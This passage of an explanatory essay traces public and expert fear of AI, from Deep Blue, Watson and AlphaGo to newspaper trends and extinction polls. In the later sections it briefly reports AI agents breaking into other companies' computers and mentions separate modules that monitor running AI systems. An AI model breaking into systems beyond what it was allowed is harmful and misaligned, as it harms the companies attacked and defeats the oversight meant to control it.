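Krauthammer expected a more general intelligence to take perhaps decades, which was a reasonable guess, and self-awareness and an independent will to take a few centuries more. He presented these developments as certain, writing "Only the time frame is in question," but his time frame was one of the more cautious parts of the essay.

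Few others went so far. *Computers checkmate human brain*, a column in the student newspaper The Minnesota Daily, asked whether Deep Blue meant "mankind's end". In Japan, Hards noted in *Man vs. Machine* that many editorials around the world now rated machines above people, and said that talk of a revolution made him chuckle.

### Why people joked about overlords

When Jennings saw that he could not catch Watson, he wrote under his last answer, "I, for one, welcome our new computer overlords." He was adapting a line from The Simpsons, in which a newsreader prepares to serve an invading race of giant ants. Salon had already opened an article with "robot overlords" the day before the final episode aired, and readers of *Could Watson parse a snowclone?* (2011), a post on the linguists' blog Language Log, discussed the line as a stock formula into which people insert whatever threat they currently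 face.

Jennings kept the same tone in his essay. He wrote that he had expected to be the hero but found himself the villain in front of an audience of IBM programmers and executives. An engineer told him that the team had studied his old games and that there was a lot of him in Watson. He decided that the machine was a triumph of human ingenuity and that the story had a happy ending, at least until the system became sentient and worked out the nuclear launch codes, which he thought was "years away".

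The Week's round-up of opinion, *'Jeopardy!' Are machines smarter than humans?*, had four headings: pride in human ingenuity, dismissal of the match as a publicity stunt, curiosity about the future, and complaints about the buzzer. None was about fear. Press comment doesn't show what viewers felt, and some of them may have joked because they were uneasy. But a writer who expected Watson's successors to kill people could easily have said so.

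Academics mostly argued about whether Watson could think. The philosopher John Searle said it could not, in a newspaper article quoted in Warthen's *Just FYI*. Searle imagined himself locked in a room with Chinese symbols and a rule book in English for handling them. By following the rules, he could give sensible answers in Chinese without understanding a word. He thought Watson was in the same position and did not know it had won. Another philosopher, Alva Noë, compared Watson's understanding of its surroundings to an ant's grasp of public health, according to Outside the Beltway's *More on Watson*.

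These arguments may be right about consciousness, but they give little reassurance, because a machine does not have to be conscious to be dangerous, just as Watson did not have to know it was playing Jeopardy to win $77,147 on the show.

A blogger at The New Atlantis wrote that if Watson's win was the Singularity, it was "damned underwhelming", because Watson was essentially a search engine with some language processing added. It did well when a clue contained distinctive words and badly when it had to combine facts or understand a pun. One reader replied that finding a page that contains the answer is far easier than producing the answer. The reader added that Watson's repetition of one of Jennings's wrong answers proved nothing about its language skills, because it could not hear him.

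The AI researcher Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford asked who would have thought such a thing possible 20 years earlier. In *Watson*, Goertzel (2011) considered Watson much closer to "a supercharged search engine" than to "a prototype robot overlord" and did not expect it to take over jobs or start a Singularity. But he was confident that its descendants would stop making stupid mistakes within ten years, and he thought its technologies would probably contribute to superhuman AI when that came. Almost no one else who reacted to Watson distinguished between what it could do and where such work was heading.

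Most people judged the danger by the machine in front of them. Deep Blue needed a person to move its chess pieces, and Watson placed Toronto in the United States. In 1997 chat-show hosts pointed out that Deep Blue could not jump over a fence or go on a date. Nobody had yet seen a capable machine with broad abilities, so it was much easier to see what these machines couldn't do than to imagine what later ones might. Deep Blue's victory led to no visible disaster in the 14 years before Watson's, which may have made the danger seem even smaller. In 2011 The Atlantic's cover carried the line "Why Machines Will Never Beat the Human Mind", the opposite of Newsweek's message, though Mother Jones complained that the article inside contained no such claim.

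Fear for jobs survived this test because people already knew of workers who had been replaced by machines, and a machine needs only a narrow skill to replace someone whose job depends on it. Fear of extinction required people to imagine a general machine with its own goals, and the only familiar examples came from films. David Ferrucci, who led the Watson project, said that people kept asking him if it was HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. He told them that his model was the helpful computer in Star Trek. Ferrucci and his questioners both discussed the danger by referring to fiction, so a joke about overlords was a natural reply.

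Kasparov's own fear has since shifted from machines to the people who use them. In an August 2026 interview excerpted in Friedel's *Kasparov on machine intelligence* (2026), he said that the danger comes from "bad actors" and that humans "still have a monopoly on evil". He now thinks machines amplify whatever people want to do. IBM told him something similar in 1997 but mentioned only the good uses.

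## Fears after AlphaGo's victory in 2016

The best Go players could still beat any computer for almost twenty years after the best chess players no longer could. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines and compete for territory. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's AI company DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in Seoul. More than 200 million people watched, according to *Defeated by artificial intelligence, a legend in the board game Go warns* (Wakabayashi and Young, 2024). Few people saw Watson's win as a threat to humanity, but AlphaGo's win made at least some viewers fear for human survival.

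### Learned judgement and search

A game of Go lasts about 150 moves, with about 250 choices at each, which makes roughly 10³⁶⁰ possible games. Examining every possible sequence of six moves would take two weeks at Deep Blue's speed.

DeepMind got round this with neural networks that learned which moves were worth considering. *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) describes the steps. A "policy" network first learned to imitate strong human players from about 30 million of their moves. By itself it won only 11 per cent of games against Pachi, an older Go program. A copy then played more than a million games against earlier versions of itself, becoming more likely to repeat moves from games it won and less likely to repeat moves from games it lost, until it beat Pachi 85 per cent of the time. A "value" network learned from another 30 million such games to estimate the winner from a single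 position.

During a match, AlphaGo searched ahead through possible moves. The imitating network suggested moves, the value network scored the resulting positions, and a faster, cruder program played some of the games to the end to give a second estimate. If, for illustration, the suggestions narrowed the choice to five moves a turn, looking six moves ahead would mean checking about 16,000 lines of play instead of 244 trillion.

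According to *AlphaGo and AI Fears* (Conn, 2016), an article for the Future of Life Institute, which works on dangers from advanced technology, most AI researchers would have said a few months earlier that such a victory was about ten years away. They believed that a program would have to divide the board into separate fights, analyse each one and combine the results, as people do. Nobody knew how to build such a program, and progress had stalled for years, but AlphaGo won without this approach. The researchers' forecast was too late, unlike Good's forecast of an intelligent machine by 1978, which had been far too early.

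### Two moves in Seoul

Lee accepted the match because he thought it would be fun, and it did not occur to him that he might lose. He lost the first three games. In the second, AlphaGo's 37th move astonished the commentators, who almost all agreed that no human would have played it. The network that imitated human players gave a 1 in 10,000 chance that a strong player would choose the move, but the search rated it highly. Lee had thought of AlphaGo as a machine for calculating probabilities, and this move persuaded him that it was creative.

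Lee Sedol won the fourth game with move 78, which Google estimated had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played. AlphaGo's search spent little time on moves that its network considered unlikely, which is probably why it failed to anticipate this one. AlphaGo was stronger than any human player, but it still had a weakness that its makers had not found and that one of the world's best players needed four games to expose.

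Google saw the match as a good sign that AI could solve other problems, because similar programs might find solutions that people don't see. The same ability makes a badly chosen objective more dangerous. If experts in a 2,500-year-old game can't foresee a move, the operators of Wiener's war machine would be even less likely to foresee its strategy.

### How people understood the match

The best evidence that the match frightened people comes from South Korea, where Oh and colleagues (2017), in *Us vs. Them*, interviewed 22 people about it. The participants tended to speak of AlphaGo as an "other", as if it were comparable to a person, and dreaded that it might return as an existential threat. The interviews show what this fear was like, but 22 people are too few to show how common it was. "Existential threat" may also include milder worries than extinction, such as a loss of purpose. A British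 poll published at about the same time found widespread fear, but the poll was not about AlphaGo.

A 2020 content analysis, which combined counting with close reading, found that the Chinese press was more likely than the American press to present AlphaGo as non-threatening. The researchers attributed the difference to culture and to each country's understanding of Go. That explanation is plausible, but a comparison of two countries can't establish the cause, because China and the United States differ in many other ways, including how much the government controls newspapers.

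In *Deep new*, Bory (2019) compared the stories told about Deep Blue and AlphaGo, using newspapers, magazines, biographies, live broadcasts and documentaries. In his account, IBM and the broadcasters presented Deep Blue's 1997 match as a struggle between humankind and an obscure but humanlike machine, while DeepMind and the media presented AlphaGo as a transparent, unhumanlike program that people could cooperate with.

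Bory overstates the contrast. Minocher (2024), in *The technological drama of AI*, objects that much of the coverage in 2016 was still about man against machine, and that AlphaGo was hardly transparent to Go players, who could not use it. The companies' own messages were also more alike than Bory suggests. IBM denied on its website in 1996 that people and machines were competing, and Google wrote twenty years later that "AlphaGo is really a human achievement". The people Oh's team interviewed still saw a confrontation.

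Minocher studied Go players' newsletters and more than 800 posts from an online forum between 2016 and 2020, and describes how players helped to create an alternative program, Leela Zero. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on game-playing AI, reports sadness among players at first but mostly enthusiasm for AlphaGo's new style.

Go commentators also learned to defer to machines. *When AI Becomes Routine* (2026) covers ten years of Korean Go commentary, in which commentators came to pass on a program's recommendations with phrases such as "It says to block on this side now". One called a move the AI's answer but admitted that it was hard for a human to find. Another was sure that the programs had weaknesses, although nobody had found them. In Go this deference is harmless and usually correct, but scenarios in which humans gradually lose control to AI begin with the same habit in companies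 and government ministries.

### The "AlphaGo shock"

A reporter who covered Go for the South Korean newspaper JoongAng Ilbo said that the night after Lee's first defeat was "very gloomy" and that many people drank. South China Morning Post's *Now it's personal* quoted one headline about the "Horrifying Evolution" of artificial intelligence.

*The AlphaGo shock*, an editorial in the same newspaper, Korea JoongAng Daily, on 16 March, was much less frightened and did not discuss whether people could control the machines. It expected AI to help or replace people at work sooner than they thought, but it mainly complained that South Korea made memory chips and neglected software. It asked the government to invest in research and teach young people about AI.

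On 17 March, two days after the last game, President Park Geun-hye said South Korea was "ironically lucky" to have learned the importance of AI "before it is too late", in a speech quoted by Behind the Black's *South Korea commits almost a billion dollars to AI research*. GovInsider's *South Korea to spend $840 million on AI research* reports that the government promised 1 trillion won, about $840 million, over five years, and support for a research centre that private companies were setting up. Some academics complained that industry was getting the money. Officials can hardly have designed such a programme in two days, so they probably already had the plans and used the match as an occasion to announce them.

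Maeng (2018), in *"Alphago Shock" and AI's Effect on Korean Society*, argues that vague language helped to widen support for AI. People with different aims could use both "AlphaGo shock" and "Fourth Industrial Revolution", a slogan from the 2016 World Economic Forum. For example, a worried parent and a software company could both say that the country had to respond to the shock.

The Korean government did consider the harm AI might do. The World Bank's *What is Korea's Strategy to Manage the Implications of Artificial Intelligence?* explains that the government planned a second strategy, on AI's effects on society, alongside the one for industry. But the World Bank's questions about the second strategy were mostly about jobs, inequality and welfare.

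South Korea's investment in AI outlasted the alarm over the match. On 17 March 2026, ten years to the day after Park's speech, the science ministry announced plans to put 10 trillion won into AI that year, ten times what Park had promised over five years, according to Associated Press of Pakistan's *S. Korea eyes 10 tln-won investment in AI sector via state fund*. Governments that never had an AlphaGo shock have also spent heavily, so the match can't explain all of this spending. Public feeling is harder to trace. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020) asked about 10,000 people in eight countries what feelings AI brought to mind. Of the eight countries, South Korea had the highest share of answers about usefulness (19 per cent) and the future (38 per cent), and the lowest about excitement (6 per cent). These answers don't suggest widespread terror, though people can find AI useful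 and still fear it.

The country's fear of machines quickly turned into a fear of falling behind other countries. This is discouraging for anyone worried about races between developers, because a public demonstration of AI's abilities led a government to build more AI at a faster pace.

### Why Lee retired

Lee retired in November 2019. He told the Yonhap news agency that even if he became the best player in the world, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated", Gizmodo Australia reported. He was also in a dispute with the Korean Go association over membership fees, so AI was not his only reason.

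His later explanations are more about what Go meant to him than about losing. In 2024 he told Wakabayashi and Young that his "entire world was collapsing" after the defeat and that he could no longer enjoy the game. He gave a fuller account in 연 (2026), in *나도 AI로 직업을 잃은 사람...당황할 필요없다"...이세돌 교수[AI WORLD 2026]*, a Korean newspaper interview. He said he had learned Go as an art with no right answers, but players now studied from what was in effect an answer sheet. He had hoped to inspire others by showing where the game could go next, and that hope made little sense once his job was to understand and follow a machine.

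Lee calls himself the first person to lose his job to AI, though Jennings and Kasparov had already made similar claims. Lee's claim is stronger in one respect, because he did give up his profession. But nobody dismissed him, and other people still earn a living from Go. He lost the part of the work that he valued. This is a pure case of displacement anxiety, and wage and employment figures would not show it.

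Lee Sedol thinks AI may create jobs as well as destroy them. He would play AlphaGo again, and mainly regrets preparing so badly. In *8 years later* (Lee, 2024), he wrote that he was optimistic about AI as long as people set clear principles for it, though he was writing on the website of the company that built AlphaGo. Few people predicted that access to the same AI programs would widen the gap between Go players, but he said in 서울신문's *'알파고 대국' 10주년 맞은 이세돌 "상위 기사들이 AI 활용 잘 해…* (2026) that it has, because the best players make better use of them.

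In July 2026 the world's top-ranked Go player, Shin Jin-seo, beat the program KataGo by two games to one. *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… '인간지능' 희망을 봤다* (권, 2026) presented the result as a sign of hope ten years after the AlphaGo shock. But Shin had a two-stone handicap in his favour, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), and he had five hours to think, while KataGo had to play each move within 20 seconds. He started the deciding game with an estimated lead of 18½ points and won by 11½, so KataGo made up about seven points during the game.

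### What researchers inferred

According to Conn, Stuart Russell was impressed that AlphaGo's design contained nothing "really radically new". Tree search, neural networks and learning from rewards had all existed for decades. He concluded that these techniques might be more powerful than researchers had thought, and said he was glad AlphaGo hadn't won 5–0.

The next ten years proved him right. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go in 2017 without any human games, and AlphaZero applied the same method to chess and shogi, a similar Japanese game. MuZero then learned to plan in Atari video games without being given the rules. Dean also credits the same family of methods with compressing YouTube videos about 4 per cent better and solving mathematical olympiad problems.

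Victoria Krakovna, a machine-learning researcher and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, thought that if combining old components could produce such a large advance, fewer new breakthroughs might remain before general AI. Her view has held up fairly well, but not completely. Today's leading models grew out of programs that predict text, and they rely on the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published only in 2017. But they are trained in much the same order as AlphaGo was, first by imitating people and then by trial and error.

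Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, takes the speed of AlphaGo's victory as evidence that AI will not pause at human level. AI did not pause there in Go, but its progress on other tasks has been less smooth. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents still failed most complex coding tasks in one part of the company's engineering, although AI had by then solved mathematical problems that no person had solved. A system can be far above human level at one task and below it at another, so there may be no single moment at which AI passes people.

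Many others thought that winning a board game showed little about general intelligence. Google itself wrote that it was "still a long way" from a machine that could learn the full range of human intellectual tasks. The physicist Gleiser, in *Is the Fear of Intelligent Machines Justified?*, complained of "near-apocalyptic" coverage and pointed out that one ranking placed Lee only fifth in the world. By contrast, Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Master* called the win a decisive step towards AI overtaking natural intelligence.

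The sceptics were right that AlphaGo could only play Go and had no reason to resist being switched off, but their argument was a poor guide to how soon systems with broader abilities would arrive. Ten years later, AI agents were carrying out research tasks that would take a skilled person days, and some had broken into other companies' computers. AlphaGo's victory did not show that this would happen, so anyone who predicted it from the match alone was partly lucky. Conn found that AI researchers did not expect AlphaGo to lead to humanity's destruction any time soon and were more worried about jobs. Oren Etzioni's dispute with Allan Dafoe and Russell later that year was about the longer term.

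Dean wrote her account in November 2026, when people were thinking about AI's mathematical results, and looked back at AlphaGo as an earlier and narrower case. She agrees with a DeepMind engineer that AlphaGo was a simple program, but acknowledges the melancholy around Lee's defeat. She compares the machines, and there is still little evidence for comparing the public's reactions to them. One difference is that an AI proving a theorem doesn't defeat a human champion in public, as AlphaGo did in a match that 200 million people could watch.

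## What newspapers and polls show about public fear

Most recorded reactions to Deep Blue, Watson and AlphaGo come from journalists, experts and players, who may not have felt the same way as the general public. Newspaper archives cover many more years, and polls include people whose views would otherwise go unrecorded. Both suggest that fear of AI has grown, but the level of fear measured in polls depends heavily on the question asked.

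### Thirty years of The New York Times

Fast and Horvitz (2017), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, measured how The New York Times wrote about AI from January 1986 to the middle of 2016. They searched more than 3 million articles and took the paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", about 8,000 in all. Three online workers rated each paragraph on five-point scales for how closely it concerned AI and how optimistic it was. They also chose, from a fixed list, any hopes or fears it expressed. One fear on the list was loss of control, with Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films, as an example.

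Fast and Horvitz counted an article as optimistic if its average rating was above the midpoint of the scale and as pessimistic if it was below. They counted it as expressing a fear if at least one worker ticked that fear for any paragraph. They then calculated the share of each year's AI articles that expressed each fear.

Coverage of AI shrank after the AI industry slumped in 1987, reached its lowest point in 1995 and rose steeply from late 2009. Over the whole period, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one. But the share of articles mentioning loss of control more than tripled between the 1980s and the last few years of the study. Fear for jobs also rose sharply, while complaints that AI was making too little progress peaked in 1988 and then became rarer.

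Few AI articles mentioned loss of control at all, so the coverage could stay cheerful while this fear grew. Regular readers would have seen a bigger change than the tripling suggests, since AI articles also became more common. If AI's share of the newspaper doubled over the same years, for example, readers would have come across the fear six times as often.

### How reliable the count is

The tripling is based on only 231 mentions of loss of control in thirty years, an average of fewer than eight a year. Around 1995, when coverage was sparse, one or two articles could have changed the percentage a lot.

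Fast and Horvitz counted a paragraph as a mention if just one worker voted for it, because a stricter rule would have left them with fewer mentions. They tested the rule on a different fear, the military use of AI, and found that 81 per cent of the paragraphs labelled with one vote did express that fear. Requiring two votes removed all the mistakes but lost 41 per cent of the genuine cases, and requiring three lost 82 per cent. If the one-vote rule was equally accurate for loss of control, about 44 of the 231 mentions were mistakes. It may have been less accurate, because a paragraph about military use is easier to recognise than one about loss of control.

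These mistakes probably did not create the trend, though. Suppose the workers wrongly ticked "loss of control" for 1 per cent of AI articles every year, while the true share rose from 1 per cent to 5. The measured share would rise from 2 per cent to 6, so a fivefold increase would look like a threefold one. The mistakes would exaggerate the rise only if the workers made them more often with recent articles.

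One newspaper is also a poor sample of public opinion, so Fast and Horvitz trained a program on the rated paragraphs and ran it on posts about AI from 2010 to 2015 on Reddit, a discussion site. Concern about loss of control became more common there too. This is modest support, because Reddit users discuss what they read in the news, and the posts don't go back to the 1980s. Sanguinetti and Palomo later compared newspaper headlines from before and after the launch of ChatGPT and found that coverage of AI had increased and become more negative, according to *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024).

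### Matches or warnings

The steep rise in AI coverage does not fit the timing of the game victories well. Chess was among the subjects that the Times linked most strongly with AI in the late 1990s, so Deep Blue certainly attracted attention, but the rise came more than a decade later. It began over a year before Watson appeared on *Jeopardy!*, and AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol only about two months before the data end.

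Fast and Horvitz say the cause of the 2009 rise is unclear, but note that it followed a revival of neural networks and a front-page story about a meeting of AI researchers on the long-term future of their field. The meeting came out of a panel that Horvitz had co-chaired. To illustrate the growing worry, they quote a 2009 article about computer scientists debating limits on research and a 2015 article about the fears of Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. Two examples are weak evidence, but both articles reported warnings from prominent people, and neither was about a machine winning a game.

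### The British poll of 2016

In March 2016 the British Science Association published a YouGov poll in which 36 per cent of the public believed that AI development threatened humanity's long-term survival. Robohub's *Survey shows public attitude towards robotics generally positive, but evokes mixed feelings* (2016) adds that 60 per cent expected robots and AI to reduce the number of jobs within ten years. Business Insider India's *Over a third of people think AI poses a threat to humanity* (2016) had reported the result by 11 March, four days before AlphaGo's last game, so AlphaGo's victory can have had little effect on the answers.

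Conn reported the poll alongside AlphaGo's win, and wrote that 36 per cent "fear AI will destroy humanity". This overstates the finding that they see AI as a threat, since someone who puts the chance of destruction at one in a hundred could reasonably call AI a threat without expecting it to destroy humanity.

### How the question changes the answer

In April 2023 YouGov asked 20,810 Americans how concerned they were that AI would cause the end of the human race, and 46 per cent were very or somewhat concerned. WIOD's *Most Americans Concerned About Rapid Artificial Intelligence Growth* (2023) reports that in an August YouGov poll of registered voters, 75 per cent of Democrats and 78 per cent of Republicans believed AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race. The two samples were different, but opinion is unlikely to have moved by 30 points in four months. The August statement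 is easy to accept because AI "could someday" be a threat even if the chance is tiny.

"Concerned" is ambiguous in another way. Someone who thinks extinction very unlikely may be concerned because it would be so terrible, or unconcerned because it is so unlikely. Polls that ask about likelihood avoid this problem, but their results still vary. In 2023, 44 per cent of Americans told YouGov that AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. In a 2026 poll for the magazine The Argument, 27 per cent of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

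Critics of YouGov's first poll suspected that its earlier questions, one of which mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity", had frightened people before they reached the question about extinction. YouGov therefore ran a second poll a few days later. It removed or moved those questions, asked about eight other possible causes of extinction, and let people answer that AI could not possibly end humanity. The result was again 46 per cent. YouGov also gave randomly chosen groups different versions of a question about pausing AI development. Support varied little, from 57 per cent when the question included no arguments to 60 per cent when it included arguments from both sides and 61 per cent when it included only the fears of technology leaders.

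Naming a particular cause of extinction seems to affect people's answers more. In the second poll, 43 per cent were concerned about the human race ending, but 66 per cent were concerned about nuclear weapons ending it. These answers are inconsistent, because nuclear weapons are only one of the ways the human race could end. The figure for AI differed from the general figure by only 3 points, about the same as the margin of error. Early in 2026, YouGov asked about "a technology" without naming one, and 41 per cent were concerned that it would end the human race.

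Headlines can exaggerate poll results. In September 2026, several outlets covered what appears to be a single poll for Politico. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds of respondents saw at least a moderate risk. Common Dreams turned that perceived risk into fear in its headline, *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), and Landymore (2026) turned it into terror in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*.

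### A fear that few people name

Far fewer people mention AI when they have to choose among dangers. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey of Americans, respondents could pick up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list of eleven. Only 16 per cent picked robots or AI, compared with 55 per cent for nuclear war, 34 per cent for climate change and 22 per cent for an asteroid. When British adults had to name three likely causes of extinction in the next century without a list, an estimated 9 per cent mentioned AI and 58 per cent climate change.

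The same gap appears in politics. In The Argument's poll, only 6 per cent of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. The figure was roughly 7 per cent among the 27 per cent of voters who thought AI was likely to cause extinction and about 5 per cent among everyone else, so those who expected extinction were barely more likely to treat AI as a priority. Some of those who expected extinction but did not name AI may have meant the distant future, or thought that no politician could do anything about it, but many had probably not thought about the question until the pollster asked.

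More people worry about other harms from AI than about extinction. In a YouGov poll of Americans in spring 2026, 18 per cent were very concerned that AI would end the human race, while 57 per cent were very concerned about a decline of human oversight in decision-making. The second worry is close to the gradual loss of control that Christiano and others describe. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 52 per cent of Americans worry more about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent worry more about AI agents acting by themselves. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that eight in ten want AI kept under human control.

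The table lists the main polls in order. Words in quotation marks come from the question or from a published summary of it.

| Date | Source | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2016 | Robohub | British public | Whether AI "poses a threat to the long term survival of humanity" | 36% believed it does |
| April 2023 | YouGov | 20,810 US adults | How concerned they were that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth" | 19% very, 27% somewhat |
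| August 2023 | WIOD | Registered US voters | Whether AI "could someday pose a threat to the existence of the human race" | 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans believed it could |
| August 2025 | YouGov | 1,128 US adults | Up to three things "most likely to cause human extinction" | 16% chose robots or AI |
| March–April 2026 | YouGov | 1,099 US adults | Same as April 2023 | 18% very, 27% somewhat |
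| May–June 2026 | Jain | 3,008 registered US voters | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% thought it likely |
| September 2026 | Common Dreams | US public | How great the risk is that AI will destroy humanity | 63% saw at least a moderate risk |
| September 2026 | Quinnipiac University Poll | US adults | How concerned they were that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | 38% very, 35% somewhat |

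### Whether the fear has grown

The first and last rows come from different countries and different questions, so the last column does not show that fear doubled between 2016 and 2026. Measuring a change requires repeating the same question, which few polls do.

The longest such series in the United States is about AI in general. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) gives the share of adults who feel more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. It was 37 per cent in 2021 and 38 per cent in 2022, then rose to 52 per cent in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. It has stayed between 50 and 52 per cent since then, although AI has become far more capable.

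The share of people in Britain who saw AI as a top threat to human survival also jumped 10 points in 2023, after YouGov had tracked it for six years. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial* (2023) connects the rise with ChatGPT and with a public warning about extinction from senior figures in the field. These came within a few months of each other, so the poll can't separate their effects.

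Americans gave almost the same answers to YouGov's question about the end of the human race in April 2026 as in April 2023, but their answers then split along political lines. In 2023, 42 per cent of liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned. By September 2026 the figures were 61 and 44 per cent, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Both groups had access to news of more powerful AI and of agents breaking into other companies' computers, so that news cannot fully explain why only liberals became more worried. Liberals may have trusted the warnings more, or come to distrust the companies and politicians promoting AI.

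Americans have grown more concerned about AI, but most do not oppose it altogether. In the Quinnipiac poll, 47 per cent wanted companies to slow down, and 30 per cent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety.

### The public and the experts

Unfamiliarity with AI does not explain the fear. In YouGov's second 2023 poll, 63 per cent of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37 per cent of those who never used them. Age may account for some of the difference, since 60 per cent of adults under 30 were concerned and only 30 per cent of those aged 65 or over. When YouGov asked about "a technology" in 2026, 43 per cent of people who had worked in the technology industry were concerned, compared with 41 per cent of the whole sample, though most people in that industry do not build AI.

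Academic AI experts are less worried than the public about AI in general. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 experts to rate short descriptions of things AI might do or cause. Each person rated 15 descriptions, chosen at random from 71. The experts thought the developments more likely, less risky and more beneficial than the public did, and gave risk less weight relative to benefit when judging whether a development was good or bad.

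This comparison is only partly relevant to extinction. One of the descriptions was "AI considers humans as a threat", but others were about topics such as jobs, medicine and art. An expert who expects AI to be safe in hospitals may still fear that a much more powerful system would escape human control.

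## How AI researchers moved from reassurance to public warnings

In 2009 a panel of leading AI researchers suggested telling the public that runaway machines were unlikely. In September 2026 the head of alignment science at Anthropic wrote that AI had a better than one-in-ten chance of killing everyone within a decade. Researchers' survey answers changed much less than public statements did. Their median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5 per cent in both 2016 and 2023.

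### The panel of 2008 and 2009

Eric Horvitz, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), convened the panel in 2008 and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. Its 25 members included Andrew Ng, Tom Mitchell and Oren Etzioni. AAAI asked them to respond to fears that people could lose control of computers, and named Good's intelligence explosion and Vinge's singularity as sources of those fears. Most of the panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar, where the biologists had met in 1975.

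Horvitz and Selman's interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), described "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control. The group that studied these fears suggested telling people outside the field how unlikely such outcomes were and why scientists felt comfortable. It also wanted to shift attention to AI's benefits and to nearer-term problems.

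The report gives little argument for this confidence. It mentions that AI researchers found their own progress somewhat disappointing, but that is a reason to expect powerful machines later, not safer ones. The panel was ready to reassure the public even though some of its members thought more research was needed to define an intelligence explosion, work out its possible forms and estimate how likely each was.

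The panel did better on nearer dangers. It warned that malicious software might one day learn about people and organisations over a long period and then secretly do costly damage. The panel knew of no such case, but recommended investing in defences before one occurred.

The attempt at reassurance did not go smoothly. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists among its press coverage a July 2009 New York Times article headlined "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man".

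### Why opinion changed within five years

In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides on the Future of Life Institute's website, Selman recalled that the panel had seen no great urgency. The warnings came from outside the field, and members found them alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped". Five years later, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds because progress seemed to be speeding up dramatically.

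Selman's main explanation was that machines had begun to see and hear. For fifty years researchers had built programs for reasoning and planning, assuming that something else would supply the perceptions. Selman said that even Stanley, a self-driving car from 2005, drove around "blind". Once perception worked, researchers could connect it to decades of existing methods.

The advance came from neural networks, whose core ideas dated from the mid-1980s. They had needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data, and many researchers had given up on them in the meantime. Selman admitted that the field had not predicted the advance, even though the panel's confidence had rested on its members' sense of how fast their field was moving.

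He still saw important gaps, such as common sense. One of his examples, from Etzioni, was the sentence "The large ball crashed right through the table because it was made of Styrofoam." A reader knows at once that the table was made of Styrofoam, but computers at the time had trouble working this out.

More researchers now expected human-level AI, but they did not agree on what to do about it. The biologists of 1975 could reduce their risks by physically containing their experiments. Selman thought AI researchers might agree to ban lethal autonomous drones, but would find it much harder to restrict the underlying technology, since automated cars and trading systems need it too. He preferred building safeguards into AI, including separate AI modules that would monitor a running system. Companies now monitor their AI agents in much the same way.

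### From a newspaper article to a statement on extinction

In May 2014 the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek published an article in The Independent with Stuart Russell. Prompted by the film *Transcendence*, they argued that dismissing superintelligent machines as science fiction could be humanity's worst mistake. They wrote that if aliens announced they would arrive in a few decades, people would not simply reply that they would leave the lights on, but that this was roughly how the world was treating AI. Russell was the only AI researcher of the four, so a critic could still say that the alarm came mostly from outside the field.

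In January 2015, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". Thousands of people signed it, including both chairs of the AAAI panel. The letter asked for AI systems that "do what we want them to do" and did not mention extinction, and it was mild enough for Yann LeCun to sign. The signatures therefore show that safety research had become respectable, but they are little evidence of how many signatories feared a catastrophe. Elon Musk gave $10 million for the research.

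The dispute over what researchers believed came into the open in 2016. Etzioni, who by then ran the Allen Institute for AI, arranged a survey of AAAI's fellows, an honorary group of senior researchers. The fellows were given Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when they thought people would achieve it. Of the 193 fellows, 80 replied. None chose the next ten years, 7.5 per cent chose ten to 25 years, 67.5 per cent chose more than 25 years, and 25 per cent chose never. Etzioni reported the results in MIT Technology Review under the headline "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity".

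Allan Dafoe and Russell replied in the same magazine that the survey was about when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be a threat. Someone can expect it in forty years and still think it very dangerous. Russell himself favoured the answer "more than 25 years". He and Dafoe also pointed out that three-quarters of the fellows thought superintelligence would arrive at some point.

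Dafoe and Russell were right about what the survey showed. Etzioni had a better case against the opposing evidence, which came largely from a poll by Vincent Müller and Bostrom. He objected that many of its respondents had been at conferences on general AI or the philosophy of AI, which were likely to attract people who took superintelligence seriously.

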